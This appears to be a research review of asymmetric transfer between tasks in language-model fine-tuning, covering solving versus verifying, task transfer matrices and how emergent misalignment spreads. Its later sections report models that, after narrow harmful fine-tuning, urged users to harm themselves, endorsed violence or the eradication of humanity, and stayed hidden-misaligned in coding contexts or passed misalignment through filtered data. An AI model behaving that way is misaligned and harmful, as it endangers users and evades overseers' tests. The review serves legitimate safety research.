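The gains in solving also do not show that these models became good at checking their own answers. Wang, Yue and Chen found that their models did worse when asked to critique and revise their answers than when they answered directly. In contrast, the 1.5B model that Chen and colleagues trained on verdicts improved on three of four benchmarks when its own verdicts were added to a majority vote.

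### Code and images

Training on verdicts alone has been less successful with code. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen3-4B for judging whether another model's programs were correct. They replaced different shares of the usual training on writing programs with this task, keeping the total amount of data fixed.

| Share of verdict training | Average coding score |
|---|---|
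| No further training | 44.8 |
| 0% | 45.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

Some training on verdicts helped, but training only on verdicts barely changed the model's performance. Ruan and colleagues suggest that training only on verdicts inclines a model to judge programs instead of writing them. Siboni and Rostami also report that including critique tasks in training mixtures had a negative effect.

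The difference from mathematics makes sense if solving is a step in checking. A maths problem with a single numerical answer is easy to check by solving it again. A program is easier to reject by finding one input on which it fails, which gives little practice at writing a correct program. But answer training also raised the coding score by only 0.9 points, so there was little gain for verdict training to match.

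Experiments with images come closer to the original claim in both directions. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model to choose the better of two responses to a question about an image. The model's average on nine tests of reasoning about images rose from 43.2 to 45.8. Four models with the same starting point, trained on answers instead, scored between 42.7 and 46.9. On two tests of judging responses, the judge's average rose from 62.0 to 68.1, while the four answer-trained models fell to between 32.3 and 59.8.

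Training on judging thus improved answering, while training on answering worsened judging, whichever measure of transfer is used. But the four answer-trained models came from different projects with different data. The lowest score may also reflect a failure to follow instructions, since even guessing between two responses should be right about half the time. Training the same model on answers and on judgements with matched data would be a fairer comparison.

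These experiments provide little evidence about larger models. The reward experiments stop at 8 billion parameters and the critique fine-tuning at 14 billion, far below the leading models of 2026. In the main study, the asymmetry disappeared at 7 billion parameters, so larger models may not show it.

### Recognising and recalling facts

Models can often verify plain facts that they cannot recall, so checking such a fact cannot require producing the answer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. The training data contained only statements. Throughout training, they asked the models to supply each answer and to judge correct and incorrect answers.

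Models in all four families improved at verifying the invented facts before they improved at producing them. When the models continued training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. Larger models showed a similar gap on real facts with limited coverage. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time, but it accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of incorrect ones. The gap mostly disappeared on well-covered facts.

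These results show that the same statements support verification sooner than question answering. Verification might need a weaker memory, just as people can recognise a name that they can't recall. The results are not evidence of one-way transfer, because Davidson and colleagues did not train the models to answer questions or give verdicts.

The same explanation fits what happened when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version. The models began to produce the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but they still accepted both as correct. Separate stores of knowledge for generation and verification could produce this result, but so could a single store if generation used the strongest association and verification accepted any association above a threshold. The old answer would no longer be the strongest, but it could still be above the threshold.

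## Fine-tuning experiments that measure every pair of tasks

Solving and checking are only two tasks, so experiments on them cannot show whether abilities form a hierarchy. If task A contains task B, and B contains task C, then A also contains C. Transfer between the containing task and the contained task should then be stronger in the same direction for all three pairs. To test this, researchers need a transfer matrix that covers every pair of tasks in both directions.

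Siboni and Rostami cite an early transfer matrix for vision tasks from 2018. *TaskWeb* (2023) covered 22 language tasks, which form 462 ordered pairs, and checked whether transfer was the same in both directions for each pair. Askin and colleagues have since built matrices for emergent misalignment. Siboni and Rostami point out that the earlier language studies took each task from a separate dataset, so a difference between directions could come from the datasets' subject matter rather than the kinds of task.

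### Eight kinds of exercise from the same papers

Siboni and Rostami kept the subject nearly constant by having GPT-5-mini turn passages from 110 papers on the control of movement and its disorders into eight kinds of exercise. Four have fixed answers: filling in a blank, matching terms to definitions, multiple-choice questions with one correct option, and multiple-choice questions with several. The other four require written answers: definitions, causal explanations, "multi-hop" questions that combine two pieces of evidence, and critiques of a study's methods. The training exercises came from the 88 oldest papers and the 14,618 test questions from the 22 newest.

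Each run used the same total number of examples, split equally among the chosen sources, and left out the kind of exercise used as the target. The main experiments covered 94 mixtures in each of three settings: Qwen3-32B, Mistral-24B, and Qwen3-32B with a second collection of 951 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. The rest of the 751 runs went to four smaller Qwen3 models and to follow-up tests.

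To get from mixtures to pairs of tasks, Siboni and Rostami fitted a regression for each target T:

accuracy on T = μ_T + Σ β(S→T) z_S + error,

where z_S is 1 if the mixture includes source S and 0 if it does not. They report each β minus the average β for that target, so an effect of +5 means that accuracy is 5 points higher when this source replaces an average one.

The formula omits interactions between sources, but it predicts well. For mixtures left out of the fit, it explained 77, 75 and 56 per cent of the variation within targets in the three settings. The number of sources explained at most 15 per cent. The regression predicted that dropping three sources would raise Qwen3-32B's multi-hop accuracy by 9.9 points. The actual gain was 11.9 points, from about 22 to 34 per cent.

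### How often the two directions differ

These are the effects among the four written tasks on Qwen3-32B, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Definitions | Multi-hop | Causal explanations | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | – | +5.27 | +2.49 | +2.33 |
| Multi-hop | −1.24 | – | +10.71 | −3.85 |
| Causal explanations | −2.25 | +2.55 | – | +3.11 |
| Critiques | +0.69 | −9.72 | −2.37 | – |

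Fine-tuning on definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points, while fine-tuning on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2. Fine-tuning on critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by nearly 10 points, and fine-tuning on multi-hop questions also lowered performance on critiques, though by less. Tested against a null hypothesis of exact symmetry, the effects in the two directions clearly differed in 14 of the 28 task pairs on Qwen3-32B, 13 on Mistral-24B and 9 on the cancer abstracts. The effects clearly had opposite signs in 3, 4 and 0 pairs, respectively. The cancer collection had only about a tenth as many test questions, so its lower counts may just reflect noise.

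The two directions of transfer between tasks still have a good deal in common. We can split the matrix into the average of the two directions and half the difference between them. On Qwen3-32B, the difference part accounts for about 35 per cent of the sum of the squared entries, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the entries were unrelated.

Some of the opposite signs also depend on whether the baseline is an average source or the mixture without the added source. Critiques lower accuracy on causal explanations by 2.37 points relative to an average source, but adding an average source to a mixture raises that accuracy by 2.40 points. Adding critiques therefore makes almost no difference, and one of the three reversals on Qwen3-32B disappears. The reversal between definitions and multi-hop questions remains with the second baseline, since adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowers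 accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points, but that pair does not have clearly opposite signs on Mistral-24B. Only definitions and causal explanations have opposite signs in both models with either baseline.

Nesting would be an odd explanation even for this reversal. Under most theories of transfer through training, the richer task should be the better source. Explaining a cause seems to be the richer task here, since it seems to require knowing what the terms mean and much more. Yet definitions help causal explanations, and not the reverse. Perhaps definitions supply facts that the other exercises need.

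The scoring may also contribute. A written answer counts as correct if a separate program rates it as similar enough to GPT-5-mini's reference answer, so a source can raise or lower scores by changing how the model phrases its answers. Siboni and Rostami rescored only the single-sentence answers in eight comparisons between a selected mixture and all seven sources. The two largest effects barely changed, but two others disappeared or reversed.

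### A property of the data or of the model?

Different models produced similar matrices, which is the most important finding for questions about mechanisms. The effects on Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B correlated at 0.88. The four smaller Qwen3 models, down to 0.6 billion parameters, correlated with the largest at 0.76 to 0.92. When Siboni and Rostami changed the collection of papers instead of the model, the correlation fell to 0.55 for Qwen3-32B. They conclude that transfer is "a property of the data".

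The 0.88 agreement covers only 18 effects, all of them on causal explanations, multi-hop questions or critiques. It shows that mostly the same sources help these targets in both models, but not that the same direction is stronger within each pair. The smaller models never had definitions as a target, so their results cannot confirm the reversals that involve definitions. The best evidence about direction comes from multi-hop questions and causal explanations, the pair with the largest asymmetry in all three settings. Multi-hop questions helped causal explanations more than causal explanations helped multi-hop questions, by 8.2, 7.1 and 4.8 points.

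Agreement between models could come from shared internal features or from the exercises. Qwen and Mistral models have both learned from enormous amounts of text, and if both represent causal explanation as part of multi-hop reasoning, their matrices should match. But both were also trained on the same examples with the same scoring rule, so any shared facts, answer styles or quirks of GPT-5-mini would affect them alike. Hanneke and Kpotufe's example with cut-offs shows that the distribution of the data can produce an asymmetry without any difference in the solution.

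*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives some support to the explanation based on data. It trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same choices of training data, and their losses on test text rose and fell together as the data changed. The larger model used 175 times as much computing power, so their abilities probably differ a good deal. Training data therefore seems able to affect two models similarly even when their abilities don't closely match.

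Other evidence suggests that the internal components two tasks share also affect transfer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 400 internal components that contributed most to each task. The more of these components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one tended to lower performance on the other. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the loss. Sharing a mechanism can make transfer worse because training on one task can overwrite what the other needs. However, the number of shared components is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain one-way transfer.

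Siboni and Rostami also found that the order of training matters, not only the data. They trained Qwen3-4B on a block of definitions and a block of critiques, using the same examples in both orders. Multi-hop accuracy was 9.6 points higher when definitions came last. If later training can undo so much of the harm from critiques, the critiques probably changed how the model answers more than what it can do. Siboni and Rostami expected the more helpful source to help more when it came last, but this held for only one of five pairs of sources.

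The agreement between models therefore weakens a matrix as evidence about their internals, since the data alone might produce the same pattern. The internals could still matter. To separate the two explanations, researchers could rewrite the exercises with different wording and answer formats but the same content. If the models share an arrangement of abilities, the asymmetries should remain.

### Donors and recipients across languages

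Dymkiewicz and colleagues controlled the content differently, by using the same questions in eleven languages. They fine-tuned nine models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on at most 300 examples from one benchmark in one language at a time. The transfer between benchmarks in the same language, in percentage points and averaged over models and languages, was as follows:

| Trained on | Global-MMLU (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | ARC-Challenge (science) | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) |
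|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | – | +0.09 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| HellaSwag | +2.55 | – | +0.36 | −0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | +3.09 | +0.24 | – | −0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.71 | +1.24 | −0.43 | – |

Training on any of the other three benchmarks raises Global-MMLU scores, but training on Global-MMLU barely raises scores on the other three. This asymmetry is weak evidence that general knowledge draws on the abilities behind the other benchmarks, because the Global-MMLU examples seem to have been poor training material even for Global-MMLU. Training on them in one language raised the Global-MMLU score in other languages by only 0.69 points on average, about a quarter of the gain from training on other benchmarks.

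The gains on Global-MMLU are also suspiciously similar, given how different the three sources are. Fine-tuning on HellaSwag did not improve HellaSwag scores in other languages (−0.03), yet it raised Global-MMLU scores by 2.55 points. Fine-tuning on almost anything may have made the models slightly better at answering questions like those in Global-MMLU. Dymkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that TruthfulQA may also be a strong donor for a technical reason. The models learned to predict the whole text of its questions and answers, but only the answers on the other benchmarks.

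The target benchmark explained 49 per cent of the variation in transfer between benchmarks, and the source benchmark explained 2 per cent. For transfer between languages on the same benchmark, the target language explained 75 per cent and the source language 9 per cent. Most of the asymmetry therefore comes from how readily a target improves. For example, training in Bengali raised Spanish scores by 1.46 points and training in Spanish raised Bengali scores by 0.60, but this difference doesn't show that the mechanisms a model uses for Bengali include those it uses for Spanish.

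Unlike Siboni and Rostami, Dymkiewicz and colleagues found little agreement between models on which recipients gain most from a given donor. The typical agreement was between 0.03 and 0.13, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The two findings may not conflict, because most effects were around a point or less and each test had 400 questions, so noise could easily have reordered the rankings.

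### Latent traits and answering habits

Krishna and colleagues looked for a smaller set of abilities that could explain the results in their matrix. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on nine datasets, tested it on ten, and applied principal component analysis, which finds groups of scores that rise and fall together. Four components explained about 75 per cent of the variation. The team named them reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers, after the tasks that weighed most heavily in each.

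The 75 per cent is not evidence that these traits exist, because four components would explain roughly 80 per cent of the variation in a table of random numbers as small as the one analysed (11 rows by 10 columns). Some of the groupings are also odd. For example, the reasoning component includes Flipkart, a task in which the model sorts customer reviews into positive, neutral and negative.

The individual entries are more informative, and many appear to reflect answering habits. In one of the most extreme asymmetries in the matrix, fine-tuning on MNLI, the test of logical inference, cut the model's accuracy on Flipkart reviews from 63.6 per cent to 5.9 per cent, while fine-tuning on Flipkart left its MNLI score almost unchanged. Only 4.9 per cent of the Flipkart reviews are neutral, so a model that called every review neutral would score about the same. The MNLI training probably gave the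 model a habit of choosing one label rather than destroying its ability to recognise a positive review.

Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of labels directly by raising the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data from about 14 to 50 per cent. Accuracy on film reviews was 57.8 per cent after this training, compared with 77.2 per cent after training on the original mix. The task was the same both times, so changing how often each label appeared was enough to remove most of the transfer.

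Many sources may have helped with mathematical word problems because they taught the model a different habit, which was to finish its answers. The model had no earlier training in following instructions and at first solved only 9.8 per cent of the problems. Training on six of the eight other sources, including toxicity detection and all three sets of reviews, raised its score. Krishna and colleagues think that classification data made the model more sensitive to the grammar of the problems, but they also mention that it became less likely to stop too early. That second change would help with word problems whatever the source had taught.

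### One mapping learned in two directions

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) used pairs of short random strings instead of natural language. Each string B is paired with K different strings A, and a two-character selector z picks out one of them. A network with about 600,000 parameters learned either to produce A from B and z, or to produce B from A. Producing B from A took more training steps at every value of K, even though each A has only one B.

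| K | Steps to learn B from A | Steps to learn A from B and z | Ratio | Speed on the second task after training on the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,650 | 600 | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5,400 | 1,400 | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 9,500 | 3,200 | 3.0 | 1.07 |
| 36 | 13,050 | 7,600 | 1.7 | 1.31 |

Sahasrabudhe suggests that the network can learn one routine for using the selector and apply it to every group, whereas it has to memorise the B for each A separately. The B strings are also longer (six characters rather than four), which may slow learning to produce B from A. Both tasks use the same combinations of A, B and z, so the difference in speed does not mean that the knowledge needed for one task includes the knowledge needed for the other.

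The last column is closer to a measure of transfer. A network that had first learned B from A learned the other task more slowly when K was small and faster when K was large. The relation between the two tasks is the same at every K, so the sign of transfer seems to depend on something else, perhaps the amount of data, which grows with K. But Sahasrabudhe did not test transfer in the opposite direction, and each figure comes from a single run. Sahasrabudhe repeated some other runs with three random seeds, and the standard deviation was 22 to 71 per cent of the mean. Ratios of 3 or more therefore probably reflect a real difference, but 0.75 and 1.31 could easily be due to chance.

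Sahasrabudhe also built a hierarchical task, in which one selector chose among five groups and another chose among the four strings in each group. If the network had learned the groups first, its error would have levelled off before falling further. Instead, the network went straight from ignoring both selectors to using both. A network therefore need not learn a hierarchical task one level at a time.

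### Do the tasks form an order?

The four written tasks in Siboni and Rostami's study form a consistent order on Qwen3-32B. Definitions are the better source in all three of their pairs, followed by multi-hop questions, causal explanations and critiques. However, a consistent order could easily arise by chance. Four tasks make six pairs, and if a coin toss decided the stronger direction in each pair, 24 of the 64 possible outcomes would give a consistent order.

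A consistent order can also arise without nesting. Suppose that each task has a fixed strength as a donor, d, and a fixed receptivity, r, and that transfer is just the sum of the two:

Δ(A→B) = d_A + r_B.

The difference between the directions is then

Δ(A→B) − Δ(B→A) = (d_A − r_A) − (d_B − r_B).

Transfer is always stronger from the task with the higher d − r to the task with the lower one, so the tasks form a perfect order even if no two of them have anything special in common.

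Reinforcement learning provides a likely example. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and tested it on all four. By raw gains, puzzles were the better source in every pair that included them, followed by logic, science and mathematics. The order was reversed for how much each subject gained from training on the others, with mathematics rising by an average of 21 points, science by 14, logic by 8 and puzzles by 3. The researchers suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics and few puzzles before this training, so almost any practice brought out its mathematical ability. That would explain the order without any containment between the subjects.

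An approximation that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use in *Transferability for General Reasoning* helps explain why receptivity matters so much. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for two tasks, which show how small changes in the parameters affect the model's loss on each. A small training step of size η on task A changes the loss on B by about

−η (g_A · g_B),

and an equal step on B changes the loss on A by the same amount. The earliest transfer is therefore symmetric, whatever features the tasks use. If the optimiser rescales every step to the same length, as common ones roughly do, the loss on B falls by η‖g_B‖ cos θ and the loss on A by η‖g_A‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients. The task with the larger gradient then gains more, which is a difference in receptivity. Other asymmetries can develop as training continues and the gradients change.

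Cycles are more informative than orders, because neither nesting nor a simple difference in receptivity can produce them. Siboni and Rostami's matrix contains a cycle in which definitions are a better source for causal explanations than the reverse, causal explanations are a better source for multiple-choice questions with several answers, and those questions are a better source for definitions. But the cycle depends on comparing score changes in points across very different targets. Causal explanations change the multiple-choice score by −0.29 points, while multiple-choice questions change the causal explanation score by −3.72. These effects differ mainly because the multiple-choice score hardly responds to any source. If we divide each effect by the typical size of effects on its target, the two are nearly equal.

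The matrix from Krishna and colleagues contains a cycle that remains after such a correction. The percentages below are shares of the gain from training directly on the target task.

| Pair | Transfer in the stronger direction | Transfer in the weaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity to Flipkart reviews | +20.4 points (70%) | +10.7 points (23%) |
| Flipkart to Amazon reviews | +6.9 points (23%) | −23.6 points (negative) |
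| Amazon reviews to toxicity | +9.5 points (20%) | +1.0 points (3%) |

These three tasks cannot be nested in the order their transfer suggests, because each would have to contain the next and the last would have to contain the first. Some factor specific to each pair must therefore affect transfer, and answering habits are a good candidate given the effects of label frequency.

The rank of mathematics also varies between studies. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that it gained the most from training on other subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which compared guaranteed minimum scores instead of measured accuracy, found it the hardest target and the strongest source. Yang, Liu and colleagues found it among the weakest of six sources. If mathematical ability had a fixed place in a hierarchy of abilities, its rank should vary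 less.

The kind of reward can alter the pattern. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the reward separately. Training on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with an automatic check of the answers. Open-ended writing improved much less with automatic checks, whatever the prompts were. The apparent one-way transfer from chat to mathematics therefore depends partly on how researchers reward the answers.

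## Fine-tuning experiments on how misalignment spreads

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the GPT-4o model Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Narrow training had broad effects in this case, but the result covers only one direction of transfer, so it does not by itself show an asymmetry.

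### The missing reverse experiment

In the reverse experiment, researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful answers to everyday questions, with no code in the data, then give it ordinary programming tasks and count the security flaws. They would have to compare that count with the counts for the original model, which also makes mistakes, and for a model fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same questions, since any fine-tuning might make a model's code worse.

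Nobody seems to have published the reverse experiment, which would test whether broad harmful training makes a model's code less secure, so we do not know whether transfer between insecure code and general misalignment is one-way. The nested reading, on which writing insecure code is just one part of a general disposition to cause harm, predicts transfer in both directions. If broad harmful training clearly did not make code less secure, that would count against the nested reading.

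Domingues and colleagues came fairly close to testing whether training a model on malicious answers about many subjects also makes it write insecure code. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets, one of which contained such answers, and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, but not for writing insecure code.

The results of Domingues and colleagues also suggest that the original effect is hard to reproduce in open-weight models. After training on insecure code, their eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, although discrimination rose by 18 per cent of the maximum possible increase. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports less misalignment from code than from bad advice. One suggested reason is that models trained on code often reply with code,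 which the grader does not count as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues may also have used too low a learning rate, a tenth of the one Askin and colleagues used with similar LoRA settings.

The two newest models in the benchmark were the least affected. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour), Qwen3.8-27B shifted by 0.001 and Gemma-4-31B by 0.079, compared with 0.565 for the most affected model. But these two models barely learned the bad behaviour they were trained on, so the results don't show that newer models keep it from spreading. Training on false answers raised Qwen3.8-27B's hallucination score by 0.000 and Gemma-4-31B's by 0.010, while the most affected model's rose by 0.995. These figures come from only 23 questions, all on subjects absent from the training data, but training on sycophantic answers gave similar results.

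### Broad and narrow solutions

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice with a general solution, giving harmful answers in general, or a narrow one, giving them only on medical questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* that models learn the general solution more easily. To get a narrow solution at all, they added a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on data outside the harmful subject, measured by KL divergence from the original model. They found that the general solution was more efficient, reaching a lower training loss, and more stable, holding up better when they perturbed it.

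A penalty cannot lower the best loss a model can reach on the harmful data, so part of the difference in loss is expected. The difference in stability seems more informative. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule on one harmful dataset. They found no strong runs in which the model fit the data equally well but stayed better aligned in general.

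If this is right, the narrow solution may contain the general one, contrary to what people usually assume, even though it produces harmful behaviour in fewer situations. A model that gives harmful advice only about medicine needs whatever produces harmful advice, plus something that restricts the harmful advice to medicine. Suppose the general solution takes 100 bits to describe and the restriction takes another 20. By the measure that Achille and colleagues defined, the distance from the narrow solution to the general one is then about 0 bits, while the distance from the general solution to the narrow one is 20 bits.

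This doesn't fully explain why the narrow solution is hard to learn. A language model can already distinguish medical questions from others, so the restriction should be easy to add. But fine-tuning on medical data alone creates no training pressure to add it.

### Twelve kinds of harmful data

Most studies of emergent misalignment vary the subject of the harmful data but use only one kind of request, usually for advice. Askin and colleagues varied both, using three domains (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). A harmful tutor leaves out the dangers when explaining a topic, a harmful critic praises the riskier of two options, and a harmful summary omits the warnings in a passage. Each of the twelve combinations had 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, and every prompt came with a safe and a harmful answer.

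They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each combination and tested them on all twelve. Another AI model graded each response for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and a response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The grader agreed with a human on 88 to 96 per cent of a sample of 400, depending on the task.

Misalignment spread easily between domains but less easily between tasks. It was usually strongest when the test used the same task as the training data, though advice and tutoring also transferred strongly to each other. The training task also affected how much misalignment spread overall. In OLMo-3-7B, training on harmful tutoring gave an average misalignment rate of 62.7 per cent across the twelve tests, compared with 52.3 for advice, 46.7 for critique and 24.2 for summarisation. The averages for the three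 domains were all between 45 and 48 per cent.

Askin and colleagues show the full twelve-by-twelve matrices as heat maps, but give exact figures in both directions for some pairs in a related experiment. They trained student models to match a misaligned teacher's output probabilities on responses that a filter had judged harmless. The students still became misaligned, mostly on the same tasks as the teacher. In the table, the source is the data that made the teacher harmful. Bracketed figures are each rate as a share of the rate in a student whose teacher was trained on the target itself.

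| Pair | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring and medical advice (Qwen) | 74.8% (85%) | 44.2% (68%) |
| Medical tutoring and sports summaries (Qwen) | 25.8% (105%) | 8.5% (13%) |
| Finance tutoring and medical tutoring (Qwen) | 53.0% (81%) | 45.2% (74%) |
| Medical advice and finance critique (Llama) | 42.2% (64%) | 31.3% (36%) |
| Medical advice and medical summaries (Llama) | 18.0% (58%) | 26.2% (31%) |

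Transfer between the two tutoring datasets is nearly even, as we would expect if domain matters little. The largest asymmetry is between tutoring and summaries. Students of a medical-tutoring teacher wrote misaligned sports summaries about as often as students of a sports-summary teacher, and students of a finance-tutoring teacher did so considerably more often (42.0 per cent against 24.5). In the other direction, harmful summaries caused little misalignment in tutoring.

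On the nested reading, distorting an explanation might include everything needed to distort a summary. Alternatively, the summaries may have been weaker training material. For training, Askin and colleagues selected harmful answers with alignment scores below 30 for most tasks, but below 40 for summaries. Some of the harmful summaries might therefore not have counted as misaligned in the tests. A summary also leaves less room for harm than an open explanation, which would limit the within-task rate.

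Whether misalignment spreads more from medical advice to medical summaries or the other way depends on the measure. The raw rate is higher from summaries to advice, but as a share of the within-task rate, it is higher from advice to summaries. These figures include misalignment that the models had before fine-tuning, which averaged 6.7 per cent in one test of Llama, so small differences mean little.

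The student experiments also show that the pattern depends little on the text the students read. When a student of the medical-tutoring teacher learned from text written by the sports-summary model instead, its rates on four tests changed by less than 4 points, whereas changing the teacher changed them by up to 60 points. The text did affect how much misalignment passed to the student, with far less passing through mathematics problems than through ordinary requests. A teacher could thus pass on its own pattern of transfer through quite different data, although Siboni and Rostami concluded that transfer between skills was a property of the data. The teacher had, however, acquired that pattern from its own training data.

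### Tasks that a model has learned well

Natural tasks differ in many ways at once, so Askin and colleagues also built artificial ones. Each input was a sequence of abstract steps. A domain determined which steps could occur and in what order, and a task was a rule for picking answers. Every task had two valid answers, such as the last step in the sequence and the first. The researchers first trained a small network on both kinds of answer. They then "aligned" it by training it further on only the first kind, and "misaligned" it with ten training steps on the second kind, using one task in one domain.

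One task was to pick either a step that occurs once (the first kind of answer) or a step that occurs repeatedly (the second kind). Misaligning the network on this task raised its rate of second-kind answers on the same task by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one that shared almost nothing with the training domain. The rate also rose by 59 to 78 points on a task about the most and least frequent steps, and by 28 to 39 points on the task about the last and first steps. It hardly changed on a task about the majority step.

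In a second artificial world, misaligning a network on the task about the last and first steps raised the rate on the task about single and repeated steps by at most 5 points. Together, the two results look like one-way transfer, but the difference could also be explained by the second world having twice as many tasks, a different mix of training data, or a slightly shorter misaligning stage.

Neither kind of answer in these worlds is harmful, and the network's training data contains nothing about good or bad people. A change of behaviour can therefore spread from one task to related ones in a network that has nothing like an evil character. Larger models might still have such a character, but the spread alone is not evidence for it.

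Across the six tasks in the first world, misalignment spread further between domains when the network had learned the task well. The trend weakened but remained when Askin and colleagues divided the spread by the amount of misalignment in the training domain. They suggest that a network uses the same computations in every domain for a task it has learned well, and separate ones for a task it has learned less well. Changing the shared computations in one domain would then change them in every domain. Such a shared mechanism gives no reason to think that one domain's features contain another's.

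There were only six tasks, and the network scored at least 88 per cent on all of them, so even the "hard" ones were fairly easy for it. The network's earlier training also affected the spread. In the second world, raising the share of second-kind answers in the initial training from 32.5 to 100 per cent roughly doubled the spread from the hardest task (from about 7 to 15 per cent), while the spread from the easiest task stayed between 15 and 18 per cent.

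### Why realignment seems to spread further

Misalignment spreads selectively, but safe behaviour seems to return almost everywhere at once. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned each misaligned model again on the safe answers from each of the twelve combinations, then tested it on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects. Most of the safe datasets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever dataset had caused it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

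One possible reason is that the models had already been through extensive safety training. Fine-tuning on a few safe answers might then restore a general disposition the model already had, while harmful fine-tuning has to work against it. Askin and colleagues suggest this explanation for their student models, which copied an aligned teacher completely but a misaligned one only partly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that emergent misalignment also appears in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the explanation could be tested on that model. If safe data from one narrow task restored good behaviour just as broadly there, safety training could not be the reason.

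Much of the asymmetry may arise because a misalignment rate cannot fall below zero, so safe datasets that differ greatly in strength look equally effective once they all reach it. Askin and colleagues realigned their models with 4,100 examples. If some datasets needed only 200 examples and others needed 2,000, all of them would still have reached zero. Rates after harmful training were mostly well below 100 per cent, so differences between datasets could still show. Repeating the realignment with 50 or 100 examples might reveal that safe behaviour also spreads more easily within a task than between tasks.

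The speed of realignment can also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few safe examples erased misalignment almost immediately, then traced most of this effect to differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This is a reason to check the lengths of the safe and harmful answers used by Askin and colleagues, but it does not refute their results, since they used far more examples and were not measuring speed.

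A model can also seem realigned but still be misaligned in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when a system prompt about coding made the questions resemble the original training data, it was substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions. The safe training had therefore transferred well to ordinary questions, but less completely to the context in which the model had learned to misbehave.

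The student models of Askin and colleagues seem to have recovered more fully. Realignment with an aligned teacher reduced average misalignment from 75.3 to 0.4 per cent in Llama and from 70.1 to 0.6 per cent in Qwen, even though the tests included the kinds of prompt that had originally caused the problem. This may be because matching a teacher's full output probabilities gives a student much more information than a set of example answers.

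Reversing misalignment is sometimes harder than inducing it. In the first artificial world, adding a single direction to the aligned network's activations reduced first-kind answers from 96 to 23 per cent, while subtracting it from the misaligned network's activations raised them only from 55 to 64 per cent. The apparent asymmetry between good and bad behaviour therefore depends on the method, so it is too early to conclude that good values are more unified than bad ones.

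### Predicting the spread from distance

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* offers a simpler account in which bad behaviour spreads to prompts that the original model represents in a similar way to the training data. Let x be the original model's activations for a test prompt and μ their average over the training prompts. The distance is

d = 1 − (x·μ) / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖),

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. The researchers calculated this for 822 real user prompts, each of which it was possible to answer in a harmful way. They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and had another model rate how evil the answers were.

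Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73, so prompts further from the training data tended to produce less harm. For the original models, the correlation was only −0.07. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

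The correlation of −0.73 makes the prediction look more precise than it is. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bin averages, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relation is roughly linear and the remaining variation is independent noise, a correlation of about −0.2 across individual prompts would become about −0.7 across bins of 20, so distance would explain only about 5 per cent of the variation between individual prompts. They also report the layer with the best correlation for each combination, though they found the same trend in many layers.

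For the three advice datasets, distance may partly measure how open-ended a prompt is. Open-ended prompts were closer to these datasets, and they also leave more room for harmful answers. The insecure-code dataset did not have this confound, and distance still predicted harmful answers there.

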